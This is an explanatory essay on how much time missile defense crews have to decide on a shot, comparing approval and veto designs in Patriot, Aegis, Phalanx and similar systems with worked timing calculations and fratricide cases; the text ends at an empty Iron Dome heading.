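# Engagement time windows in missile defense and whether the human veto is meaningful

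## What does a person decide when a missile defense system fires?

Missile defense uses radars, computers and weapons to destroy missiles, rockets, drones and aircraft before they reach their targets. The missile or projectile that the defender fires is called an interceptor. At least 89 militaries operate air defense systems, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how people and machines share the work in these systems.

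Some attacks leave a crew only minutes or seconds to respond, so software does much of the work. It builds the radar picture, labels each object, predicts where the object is going and proposes or selects a weapon. Depending on the system, a person normally either has to approve the shot before the weapon fires or has a limited time to stop it. Military officers, psychologists and arms-control campaigners disagree about how meaningful either form of control is when there is so little time to think.

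### Threats and defenses

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then follows an arc under gravity. It is very fast, but its path is fairly predictable unless its warhead maneuvers. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defense (2020) sorts regional ballistic missiles by range, from close-range (up to 300 kilometers) to intermediate-range (up to 5,500 kilometers). A cruise missile flies under power, like a small pilotless aircraft, and can stay below 50 meters. A sea-skimmer is an anti-ship missile that flies a few meters above the water, where the Earth's curve hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals to hit the defenders' radar.

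The difficulty with crewed aircraft is often telling whose they are, because friendly and enemy countries may fly the same type. Drones range from hand-launched models to aircraft that need a runway. Small drones fly low and slowly, give a faint radar return, and cost so little that attackers treat them as expendable.

Patriot is the U.S. Army's mobile ground-based system against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Aegis is the U.S. Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers, and it connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Close-in guns such as the American Phalanx are a ship's last defense against threats that its missiles fail to stop. More than twenty countries had bought Phalanx by 2017, and Bode and Watts put production at over 850 systems. Iron Dome is Israel's defense against short-range rockets.

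### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the use of a weapon against one tracked object, from the decision to fire through the result. Suppose a short-range ballistic missile is falling toward an airfield that a Patriot battery protects. The Army divides what happens next into steps, and the other American services use the same steps under different names.

The battery's radar first detects an object, which at this stage is only an echo of possible military interest. Repeated echoes let the software open a track, the running record of the object's position, speed, course and label. In Patriot, one radar does nearly all of this. An older Army manual, *FM 44-100-2*, lists among the radar's functions detection, classification, identification, tracking of both target and interceptor, and guidance of the interceptor. Unless another radar or a headquarters sends information, the crew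 judges the object using data from the same radar that will help guide the interceptor.

Classification determines what kind of object a track is, such as a cruise missile or a helicopter. Identification determines whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral. An aircraft's type does not establish whose it is, but classifying a track as a ballistic missile nearly decides its identification, because the flight path is distinctive and the Army generally considers anything on such a path hostile. An operator who accepts the label "ballistic missile" has therefore accepted most of the case for firing. If the label is wrong, few of the later steps are likely to expose the mistake.

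To tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, crews rely on identification friend or foe (IFF). The defender's equipment sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment on either side may have failed. The Army still lists the lack of a proper friendly code among the grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile.

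In December 2024 the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 fighter from a nearby American carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch had come on duty unaware of a malfunction in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which made returning jets appear on its screens as unknown contacts. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The military calls the shooting of one's own or allied forces fratricide. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators considered this case entirely avoidable and blamed rushed training and failed equipment as well as mistakes made that night.

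The next step at the airfield is to work out where and when the missile will land and to pair it with a launcher and an interceptor. The launch follows. Some interceptors need the ground radar's help in flight, while others, such as the small Stinger missile, guide themselves after launch.

Last, the crew assesses the result. If time allows, it can shoot, look and shoot again. If not, Army doctrine provides for a salvo of two or more missiles fired almost at once. One decision then commits several interceptors before the crew can see the result of the first.

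### Four points at which a person can act

People can take part in this sequence before the attack, at approval, just before launch and during the interceptor's flight. The right-hand column gives the U.S. Army's terms.

| What the person does | When | What follows if nobody acts | Army measure or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the mode and the rules | Before the attack | Earlier settings stay in force | Rules of engagement, weapons control status |
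| Approves a shot | Before launch | No shot | "Engage" |
| Vetoes a shot | Before launch | In automatic mode, the system fires | "Engage hold", "cease fire" or "hold fire" |
| Aborts a shot | Between launch and impact | The interceptor flies on | "Hold fire" |

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when and at what a unit may fire. They cover kinds of objects and behavior, and their writers never see the track that later appears on the screen, but their choices can determine whether a crew fires on it. Under "weapons tight", the Army's normal setting, crews may fire only on tracks they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire on anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The same unknown aircraft is therefore off limits under one setting and a permitted target under the other. Commanders have time to deliberate when they choose the setting, but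 they know nothing about the particular aircraft that will later enter the zone.

An operator's approval applies to a single track. In its semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorizes the shot, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s. If the operator hesitates, the weapon does not fire, and a real missile may get through.

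In automatic mode, the same hesitation lets the launch go ahead, because Patriot fires unless the operator halts the engagement. To veto a launch, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, be sure enough to act on it, and act in time. Withholding approval requires none of this, so the power to veto and the power to approve differ in practice even when the operator has the same screen, training and number of seconds.

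The Army's orders for stopping a shot also differ in ways their names do not make obvious. "Engage hold" blocks the automatic engagement of one specified target, and only Patriot and THAAD, a longer-range Army system against ballistic missiles, can use it. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence against a target, but an interceptor already in the air can still hit its target. The Army uses both orders mainly to keep defenders from firing a second shot at a target that already has one on the way. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, used chiefly to protect friendly or neutral aircraft, and is the only one of the three that can stop an interceptor after launch.

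A "hold fire" order can stop an interceptor in flight only if the crew can still send it commands after launch, and it cannot stop gun rounds already fired. Where an abort is possible, the person ordering it can judge from a longer radar track than anyone had at launch. But the aborted interceptor is lost, and if the target was a real threat, there may be no time to launch another.

An Aegis intercept test failed in June 2017 after a sailor managing the data link labeled the incoming target as friendly. *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*, a note from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the label triggered the interceptor's self-destruct. This was the Missile Defense Agency's early finding, and its review was still open. On that account, the mistaken label destroyed the interceptor without anyone deciding to abort the shot. In combat, the incoming missile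 would have continued toward its target.

The person at the console may not be the one who holds these powers. The Army calls the line of commanders who can authorize an engagement the "kill chain". Under centralized control, a battery must ask a higher headquarters for permission to fire. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors the battery, whose decision stands unless the headquarters intervenes. The Army also uses the term "autonomous operations" to mean that a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters and its commander must decide alone, not that machines are acting by themselves.

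Each added level of command that must approve a shot brings another view of the airspace but takes time. Units that defend against rockets and small drones cannot wait for approval from above, so the Army delegates engagement authority to the lowest level that the rules allow.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Writers on automated weapons say a person is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot fire without that person's approval, and "on the loop" when the person supervises a system that can fire without that approval. In Hawley's account, Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

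Bode and Watts draw the line differently, using a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a person deliberates about a specific target before any attack. At the second, the person chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests. At the third, the program selects the target and the person approves it. At the fourth, the program selects the target and the person has a limited time to veto the attack. At the fifth, the program attacks without human involvement. They count the operator who approves a program's choice as on the loop, although elsewhere in the same study they describe an operator who must approve the launch as in the loop.

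The inconsistency reflects a real disagreement about what the loop is for. If its purpose is to let an operator prevent a launch by doing nothing, requiring approval is one of the stronger forms of control. If its purpose is to have a person judge whether to shoot at an object, an operator who approves a ready-made answer has done little more than one who doesn't veto it. Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed, the approval requirement effectively becomes a time-limited veto. They have a point about the quality of the judgment, but the mechanical difference remains. If the operator freezes, a system that requires approval doesn't fire, while one that only allows a veto does.

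Putting a person in the loop, or on it, does not guarantee that the person can do the job. American air and missile defense systems have been required to operate under "positive human control" for about two decades. Hawley writes that nobody has ever clearly defined the phrase, and that officials consider the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, judged that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to fall within "meaningful human control", a standard whose content is still in dispute, because they work within tight limits, aim at munitions and allow a human override. Bode and Watts quote and reject that judgment, because an override is of little use to an operator who cannot tell when the machine is wrong.

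The central question is therefore whether a person with the formal power to stop a shot can use it well in the time allowed. That includes allowing the shots that should be fired, because a crew that vetoed every engagement would avoid fratricide but let enemy missiles reach their targets.

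## How many seconds does each kind of attack leave for a decision?

The time available for a decision depends on how far away the defender detects the threat, how fast the threat is flying, how far out the interceptor must hit it, and how fast the interceptor flies. Call these D, v, R and u. A threat flying straight at the defender reaches distance R after (D − R)/v seconds. The interceptor needs R/u seconds to get there, so it has to leave that much earlier. The last useful moment to launch, counted in seconds from first detection, is therefore:

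window = (D − R)/v − R/u = (D − R(1 + v/u)) / v

The crew has only part of this time to decide, because the radar and its software need several seconds to turn the first echoes into a track, and the launcher needs time to fire. The decision window runs from the moment there is a usable track to the last moment at which firing can still stop the threat.

Engineers call the delay from detection to launch the system's reaction time. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, assume ten seconds, and the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumes eight for a hypothetical surface-to-air system. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, collected figures for real systems from manufacturers, the press and other public sources. These range from 3 to 6 seconds for Kashtan-M, a Russian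 close-in system of guns and short-range missiles for ships, to about 15 seconds for the Chinese HQ-9. The Russian Buk missile system is listed at 10 to 12 seconds. Ten seconds is a fair allowance for a missile system, though it may be slightly too long, since some of the published figures may already include the time an operator takes to press a button.

The formula also assumes the threat is heading for the launcher. A ship protecting a nearby ship often has less time, because its interceptor has farther to fly.

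### Sea-skimming missiles

For a sea-skimmer, the Earth's curve limits D. The radar horizon in kilometers is roughly:

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ is the height of the radar antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in meters. If radar waves traveled in straight lines, the factor would be 3.57. The atmosphere normally bends them slightly downward, which raises the factor to about 4.12, though Boord and Hoffman caution that the factor varies with location and conditions.

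If a ship's antenna is 20 meters above the water and an incoming missile flies at 5 meters, the missile comes over the horizon about 27.6 kilometers away. This example assumes the ship must hit it at least 5 kilometers out, using an interceptor that averages 700 meters per second. A subsonic missile at 280 meters per second takes 81 seconds to reach the 5-kilometer mark. The interceptor needs 7 of those seconds to get there, so the ship has about 74 seconds before it must launch. Against a supersonic missile at 850 meters per second, it has about 19.

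After ten seconds for tracking and launch, the crew has about 64 seconds to decide when the missile is subsonic and 9 when it is supersonic. The supersonic missile is three times as fast but leaves only a seventh of the time, because tracking, launch and the interceptor's flight take the same 17 seconds in both cases.

Both results are close to the best possible for a ship with this antenna. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) puts sea-skimmers at 2 to 5 meters above the water. At 2 meters the horizon shrinks to about 24 kilometers, which leaves the crew 12 fewer seconds against the subsonic missile and 4 fewer against the supersonic one. A missile above the horizon may still not appear on the screen, because the radar has to pick a small object out of the echoes from the waves, and the missile's own echo can fade when the direct signal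 and its reflection off the water cancel each other.

A second shot uses up more of the window. Suppose the crew wants to see whether the first interceptor worked before it fires another, and allow five seconds for the look. If the second interceptor must still hit at distance R, the first has to hit at:

R₁ = R(1 + v/u) + 5v

Against the subsonic missile, R₁ is 8.4 kilometers. To keep a second chance, the crew must launch the first interceptor within 57 seconds of detection instead of 74, which shortens its decision time by 17 seconds, or about a quarter. Against the supersonic missile, R₁ is 15.3 kilometers, and the first interceptor would have to launch about 7 seconds before the missile came over the horizon.

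The ship can still fire two interceptors at the supersonic missile, but only as a salvo. Boord and Hoffman give an example of such a salvo. A Mach 1 missile approaches from 56 kilometers, and the defender launches one Mach 1 interceptor after ten seconds and another five seconds later. The first meets the missile 26 kilometers out. The second would meet it 2.5 seconds later and less than a kilometer closer in, but the crew has to launch it more than a minute before they know whether the first hit. If the attacker flies at Mach 3 instead, the first interception happens about 11 kilometers out.

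The National Research Council describes how a defender's options narrow as attacking missiles get faster, lower and harder to detect. The defender loses the look between shots first, then the second shot, and finally any shot at all. With the numbers above and ten seconds for tracking and launch, a ship reaches that last stage when the missile flies at about 1,300 meters per second, close to Mach 4. Some missiles are faster. A Navy solicitation reposted by HigherGov warns that low-flying hypersonic missiles may spend as little as 10 seconds above a ship's radar horizon before impact. Covering 27.6 kilometers in that time means flying at about 2,800 meters per second, and the formula then leaves about one second before any tracking has taken place. (An airborne radar could raise the warning to 50 or 60 seconds, according to an abstract on Inknowvation (2021).)

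All these figures are for one missile at a time. In a saturation attack, the attacker sends more missiles or drones at once than the defender can handle one by one. Boord and Hoffman judge that the worst case is missiles arriving together from different directions, because the radar does not find them all at the same moment and launchers usually fire one interceptor at a time. Four supersonic missiles arriving this way would leave a crew little more than two seconds to think about each. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne concluded that operators should adapt the weapon system through doctrine set in advance "rather than attempt to react to the threat in real time".

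Close-in guns work inside these distances. In a typical automatic Phalanx engagement, as Watts and Bode describe it, the search radar detects the missile at 10 miles, a second radar locks on at 5, and the gun opens fire at about 2. A missile flying at 280 meters per second takes 46 seconds to get from 10 miles to 2, and one flying at 850 meters per second takes 15. With the supersonic missile, an operator would have about 6 seconds to intervene between lock-on and gunfire.

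### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile rises above the defenders' horizon long before it arrives, so how early they detect it depends mostly on the power of their radar and on warning from satellites or other radars. According to the National Research Council, missiles with ranges of 100 to 3,500 kilometers fly for 2 to 20 minutes after their engines stop. For the shorter ranges, a simple estimate of this time is √(2r/g), where r is the range and g is the acceleration of gravity. That is about 4 minutes for 300 kilometers and 7.5 minutes for 1,000.

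A battery relying on its own radar may miss most of that flight. Watts and Bode looked for Patriot's response time and found only a NATO factsheet describing it as "short", so the distances below are assumptions chosen to show the scale. A missile with a 300-kilometer range comes down at roughly 1,700 meters per second. If the battery detects it at 100 kilometers and must intercept it at 15 kilometers, with an interceptor averaging 1,000 meters per second, the formula gives 35 seconds, of which about 25 remain after tracking.

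The same battery could do nothing against a missile with a 2,000-kilometer range, which arrives at about 4,000 meters per second and would leave 6 seconds, less than the time needed for tracking and launch. If a larger system's radar detects the missile at 1,000 kilometers and its interceptor averages 2,000 meters per second and hits 100 kilometers out, the crew has almost three minutes. For medium-range missiles, the decision window can range from zero to several minutes, depending on which system is defending and what warning it receives.

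The National Research Council also gives 10 to 40 seconds for a ballistic missile's final passage through the atmosphere. Some interceptors can hit the missile only during this passage, but the defenders can launch them before it begins, so the figure is a poor guide to decision time.

Intercontinental missiles leave the most time. The American defense against them, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has interceptors in Alaska and California that strike while the warhead is coasting through space. In the Department of the Army's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense Operations* (2019), the engines burn for less than five minutes, the coasting phase lasts up to 30 minutes, and the final plunge through the atmosphere takes one or two. (Plans to intercept missiles while their engines still burn would have to fit everything into the first of these phases.)

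An engagement starts when satellites detect the launch and alert the crews. Forward radars and Aegis ships then track the missile and pass their data to the fire control system, which estimates where the missile will land. If the crew judges that the missile meets the criteria for engagement, it asks a higher authority, which approves the engagement of each threat individually. The crew also decides how many interceptors each threat requires.

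The system may have enough data to launch at this point, but it can wait for a sharper radar picture that shows which object is the reentry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead. The defenders have time in the window for this, unlike a ship facing a supersonic sea-skimmer. The interceptor can also receive new target information after launch.

In a rough budget for a 30-minute flight, the defenders have a usable track after 5 minutes, and the interceptor flies for 10 minutes and must hit at least 5 minutes before impact. That leaves 10 minutes for the crew to assess the threat, request permission and get an answer. A 20-minute flight would leave no time for this unless the interceptor also had a shorter distance to fly. Even for a 30-minute flight, the Army cites the "short timeframe" as a reason to set the minimum number of interceptors per threat in advance, though operators can change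 it during the battle.

### Anti-radiation missiles, rockets and mortars

An anti-radiation missile is hard to detect in time because it is small and is often launched close to the radar it attacks. According to Boord and Hoffman, the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance. An object that reflects one-sixteenth as much energy therefore becomes visible at half the distance.

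Suppose an aircraft releases such a missile 40 kilometers from a battery, and the missile averages 700 meters per second. If the radar detects it at once, and an interceptor averaging 1,000 meters per second must hit it 5 kilometers from the battery, the crew has about 35 seconds to decide after tracking. If the missile's faint echo delays detection until it is 20 kilometers away, the crew has only about 6 seconds.

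Rockets and mortar rounds are slower but start even closer. MANTIS, a German system of 35-millimeter guns built to protect military bases, responds in 4 to 5 seconds, according to Watts and Bode. Suppose radar detects a rocket 5 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters per second, and the gun must hit it 1 kilometer out with rounds that average 1,000 meters per second. The formula gives 12 seconds, which leaves 7 to 8 after the system responds. MANTIS's operators make their main decision earlier, when they assess the air situation and choose whether to activate the system. After that it fires without further human involvement, although they can shut it down quickly if it is shooting at the wrong target.

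### Aircraft and slow drones

Crewed aircraft can leave a great deal of time or none. The surface-to-air system in the National Academies' model has a radar range of 160 nautical miles (about 296 kilometers). An aircraft approaching at high altitude at 250 meters per second would take almost 20 minutes to fly that far. Because it may carry long-range weapons, the defenders may need to hit it well before it reaches them. If they must hit it 50 kilometers away with an interceptor averaging 1,000 meters per second, they still have about 15 minutes to decide, long enough to query the aircraft repeatedly, call it by radio and consult a headquarters.

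If the aircraft flies in 100 meters above the sea at 300 meters per second, a radar 20 meters up cannot detect it until it is about 60 kilometers away. The aircraft reaches its release point 32 seconds later, but the interceptor needs 50 seconds to reach that point. Even an instant decision would come too late to stop the aircraft from releasing its weapon, so the crew would have to deal with the weapon instead.

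Slow drones leave minutes for a decision if the radar detects them. A drone flying at 50 meters per second and an altitude of 100 meters takes about 20 minutes to arrive from the same 60-kilometer horizon. If the interceptor averages 700 meters per second and must hit the drone 2 kilometers out, the decision window is about 19 minutes. But a small drone's weak echo may not be detectable until the drone is much closer. Detection at 10 kilometers would cut the window to about two and a half minutes, still more than twice the window for the subsonic sea-skimmer.

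### What crews report

The fighting between the U.S. Navy and Yemen's Houthi movement produced some of the few public estimates by officers who had made these decisions in combat. In early 2024, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told the CBS program 60 Minutes that he estimated his ship detected Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles one to two minutes out and that he had 9 to 15 seconds to choose a response (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). CBS's article, *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, adds that crews have to choose the weapon as well as whether to fire.

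Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney gave a similar range, "nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. In that time, his crew had to establish whether the missile was inbound and within reach of the ship's weapons, and then make sure nobody was out on deck (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*).

These figures are shorter than the formula suggests. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, put the missiles' speed at about 3,000 miles per hour, or 1,340 meters per second. With an interceptor averaging 1,000 meters per second and a hit 10 kilometers out, detection one to two minutes before impact should leave between 32 and 92 seconds after tracking. Working out where the missile is heading probably takes up part of the difference. Captains also have good reason to fire well before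 the last possible moment, since an early shot leaves time for another. Smith's 9 to 15 seconds are best understood as the captain's share of a longer process, after the crew and the software have done much of the work.

Crews sometimes had a warning that formulas don't account for. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group, told 60 Minutes that a missile attack often came five or ten minutes after his ships detected a surveillance drone. An alert crew could use those minutes to prepare, but had no information about the particular track that would appear next.

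The estimate of under 20 seconds for the Red Sea comes from Tom Sharpe, a former Royal Navy commander who had been writing about aerial threats there in general. Forces News, in *How did the US Navy come to shoot down one of its own aircraft*, applied it to the crew of USS Gettysburg, which had just shot down an American fighter. The estimate was not a finding about that night, and the Navy's investigation became public only a year later, as Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) records. As a general figure, it is consistent with what the two destroyer captains reported and with the time calculated above for a supersonic sea-skimming missile. It is much too short for a subsonic cruise missile that a ship detects at the horizon, which leaves about a minute.

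### Flight time and decision time

Published figures often confuse how long a missile takes to arrive with how long a crew has to decide. In the 60 Minutes interview, the interviewer asked Cooper how much time passes between a Houthi launch and the missile reaching an American ship. Cooper answered that the destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. According to the program, the missiles could hit targets about 300 miles away at about 3,000 miles per hour, which makes a flight of about six minutes. Quoting Cooper's answer as the time for that flight would understate it by a factor of more than twenty.

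More often, sources make the opposite mistake and overstate the time a crew has. Fandom's *Sea skimming*, a wiki article, gives ships 25 to 60 seconds of "warning" when a sea-skimmer appears 28 to 46 kilometers away. That is the time until impact, so the crew has less time to decide. The figures also fit only supersonic missiles, because a subsonic one would take more than a minute and a half to cover even 28 kilometers.

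RallyPoint's *Cruise missile attacks on Navy ships will likely warrant rare combat ribbons* similarly gives 60 to 80 seconds as the time a cruise missile takes to fly 10 nautical miles at 500 to 600 miles per hour. If the ship needs to hit it 5 kilometers out with the interceptor from the sea-skimmer example, about 33 to 43 seconds are left for a decision after tracking.

The Navy's solicitation on hypersonic missiles gives a ship several minutes to detect, track and launch against a missile on a ballistic trajectory, but lists only 10 seconds until impact for a low-flying one. The difference in response time is even greater than these figures suggest, because the 10 seconds include the missile's flight all the way to impact and leave almost no time to launch anything.

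Response times such as those in Watts and Bode's catalogue measure how long a weapon takes to react, not how long its operator has to decide. If a gun takes five seconds to react, those seconds are subtracted from the engagement window. The time left for the operator depends on how far away the threat was when the radar detected it.

The table lists the two times separately. The decision times are calculated from the assumptions above, except in the row for the Houthi missiles. Everyone who must agree to a shot has to share the decision time.

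| Threat | Distance at detection, and speed | Time to impact | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimmer | 27.6 km, 280 m/s | 99 s | About 64 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer | 27.6 km, 850 m/s | 32 s | About 9 s |
| Low-flying hypersonic missile | 27.6 km, about 2,800 m/s | 10 s | None |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 100 km, 1,700 m/s | 59 s | About 25 s |
| Medium-range ballistic missile, battery's own radar | 100 km, 4,000 m/s | 25 s | None |
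| Medium-range ballistic missile, long-range radar | 1,000 km, 4,000 m/s | About 4 min | Under 3 min |
| Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile, as USS Mason's captain described it | 80–160 km, about 1,340 m/s | 1–2 min | 9–15 s for the captain |
| Intercontinental missile | Usable track 5 min after launch | 25 min | About 10 min |
| Anti-radiation missile | 20–40 km, 700 m/s | 29–57 s | About 6–35 s |
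| Rocket or mortar round | 5 km, 300 m/s | 17 s | About 7–8 s |
| High-flying aircraft | 296 km, 250 m/s | About 20 min to arrive | About 15 min before it releases a weapon |
| Low-flying aircraft | 60 km, 300 m/s | About 3 min to arrive | None before it releases a weapon |
| Slow drone | 10–60 km, 50 m/s | 3–20 min | About 2.5–19 min |

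## What does the system do if the operator does nothing?

If the operator has not decided by the time the decision window closes, the system follows its default. A system with a confirmation design does not fire until a person approves, while one with a consent-by-default design fires unless a person stops it in time.

Suppose the software has labeled 100 objects hostile. The operator checks 60 percent of them in time and always judges those correctly. If 95 of the objects are enemy missiles and 5 are friendly aircraft, then 38 missiles and 2 aircraft go unchecked. The confirmation design lets the 38 missiles through, while the consent-by-default design fires at the 2 aircraft. If the mix is 5 missiles and 95 aircraft, the confirmation design lets 2 missiles through and the consent-by-default design fires at 38 aircraft.

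More generally, let p be the share of objects the operator checks in time and q the share that are friendly. Let L be the harm from leaving a missile unengaged and F the harm from firing at a friendly aircraft. The average harm per object is:

confirmation: (1 − p)(1 − q)L

consent by default: (1 − p)qF

Consent by default does less harm when (1 − q)L is greater than qF. The operator's speed, p, drops out of the comparison. A slower operator makes both designs worse in the same proportion, so a lack of time cannot by itself show which default is better. That depends on what is in the sky and how bad each mistake would be. (The comparison assumes that operators are equally fast and accurate in both designs, which may not be true of people who mostly watch a machine work.)

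### Patriot

Patriot has both defaults, depending on the mode. Hawley considers its semi-automatic mode only slightly more automated than Hawk, the Army's previous missile system of the same class, and its automatic mode much more so. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the automatic mode's engagement logic was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

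Safeguard needed a person's go-ahead to begin, and after that its computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley finds this reasonable for a system built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. In the terms above, q was close to zero and L was enormous. Patriot works much lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use, and its software is more likely to misclassify or misidentify a track. The conditions that justified firing by default in Safeguard therefore did not hold for Patriot.

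Hawley also complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. An operator who doubts one step, such as the label on a track, can do little except halt the engagement.

Before Patriot entered service in January 1984, Hawley worked on studies suggesting that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the algorithms handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. The Army initially told crews not to use the mode. It stayed in the system because it was available from Safeguard and might help in some Cold War situations.

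In the 1991 Gulf War, crews turned on the automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that ballistic missile engagements need more automation because they are too complicated and short for a person to direct each step. But he objects that the Army then came to trust the mode without question.

The crew arms Patriot by choosing the mode and moving launchers from standby to ready. In 2003, after a Patriot unit in the Iraq war shot down a friendly aircraft, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This gave commanders another chance to review the situation before any shot. But because the system was still in automatic mode, an order to make a launcher ready also worked as permission to fire, which contributed to the shootdown of an American F/A-18.

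Public descriptions of Patriot often fit only one of its modes. Watts and Bode quote CSIS as saying that only the final launch decision needs a person, which is true of semi-automatic mode. They also quote the manufacturer's mention of a human "override", which fits automatic mode better. According to Hawley, the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot as of 2017. The mode American crews now use against each kind of threat is not public.

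### Aegis

Aegis crews can choose a different default for each kind of threat. They do this with doctrine statements, which the Navy training manual *Fire Control Systems* defines as rules for what the ship's computers do automatically with any target that meets set conditions. According to Defense Media Network, a separate "command and decision" computer applies these rules to the radar picture, and the crew controls the software aboard the ship. Some rules may only filter out clutter such as slow-flying seabirds.

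In *Army of None* (2018), the defense analyst Paul Scharre describes four settings for firing. He drew on an interview with Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training center.

| Setting | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows tracks, which a person must engage directly | No shot |
| Semi-Auto | Works out a firing solution | No shot |
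| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | No shot |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets the set conditions | A shot |

Despite its name, Auto SM is a confirmation design. A captain can use it against aircraft while using Auto-Special against cruise missiles, so one ship can have opposite defaults at once. This makes sense if few friendly objects fly like a cruise missile. But it protects aircraft only if the ship sorts its tracks correctly, because a friendly jet that met the conditions for a cruise missile would come under Auto-Special. The crew of USS Gettysburg mistook a friendly jet for a cruise missile, though that does not mean the ship was in Auto-Special at the time.

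A ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors start writing the statements months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. Only the captain can activate them or delegate that power, through written orders, to the officer on watch. When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew first runs the statements against the local traffic to see whether anything there would make the ship fire. During this test, a hardware cutout called the Fire Inhibit Switch keeps power from the weapons, so nothing can fire until someone inserts a key and turns it.

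Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active. A crew can launch within seconds in manual mode and activate prepared doctrine statements just as quickly. He would want the automatic setting if cruise missiles came in from several directions while the crew was also handling fighters, a helicopter and small attack boats, because a watch of ten or twelve people could miss something. For most of a deployment, a system run this way does not fire if the operator does nothing.

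The crew can stop an automatic engagement by vetoing it or by turning the Fire Inhibit Switch back. Turning the switch back disables all of the ship's weapons, including those needed against real missiles.

Scharre contrasts Aegis with the Patriot of 2003, whose operators chose among a handful of modes with rules that other people had written years earlier. His contrast relies heavily on Galluch, who was describing the practice he taught, and crews at sea may not always follow it. Real doctrine statements are secret, and Watts and Bode found no public figure for how quickly Aegis fires once it detects a threat.

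### Guns on ships and at bases

Phalanx can search for a threat, track it, fire, check the result and move on to the next one without anyone's approval. Watts and Bode write that crews use automatic mode when they would not have time to deliberate, and that crews can override it. In manual mode, a person gives the order to fire.

It is less clear how navies use the two modes in practice. Bode and Watts quote a 2014 statement to the British Parliament in which Lord Astor wrote that even with Phalanx, a human had to authorize the release of weapons. If he meant that someone must approve each engagement, the gun doesn't fire when the operator does nothing, but if he meant only that someone must authorize automatic mode, it does fire once that mode is on.

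Requiring the operator's approval keeps the system from firing if the operator does nothing, but it does not stop the operator from approving the wrong shot. In a 1996 accident, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri locked onto an American A-6E aircraft instead of the target it was towing. The gun was in manual control, and a review board concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

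Other short-range ship defenses are similar. The Dutch-made Goalkeeper gun runs the whole sequence alone, including choosing the next target. Russia's AK-630M reportedly needs no human supervision, although crews can direct it themselves if it is damaged or they want to fire at the shore. Once Britain's Sea Wolf missile system was live, the ship's computers assigned and engaged targets automatically, but an officer in the operations room could overrule a launch.

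Automatic mode can control more than guns and missiles. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, another page of Navy training material, describes the plan for the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines a ship's sensors and weapons. The system would show operators a recommendation or, in automatic mode, fire weapons, jam the attacker, or release decoys and clouds of radar-reflecting chaff. These responses don't all need the same default, since a decoy released by mistake does much less harm than a missile fired by mistake.

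A weapon in automatic mode still needs sailors to arm it. FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, an old Navy training slide, describes a ship with its firing devices installed and automatic engagement allowed at the commander's discretion, but operators must still take further action before anything can fire.

On land, Germany's MANTIS guns fire by default once their crew activates them. The United States sent Centurion, a land-based version of Phalanx, to Iraq as early as 2005 to protect sites such as Baghdad's Green Zone from rockets and mortars. Watts and Bode's entry does not specify whether Centurion's crews approve each burst. Rockets and mortar rounds carry no people, so the main danger of firing at them by default is to aircraft that cross the line of fire and to anyone beneath the falling rounds.

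### Iron Dome

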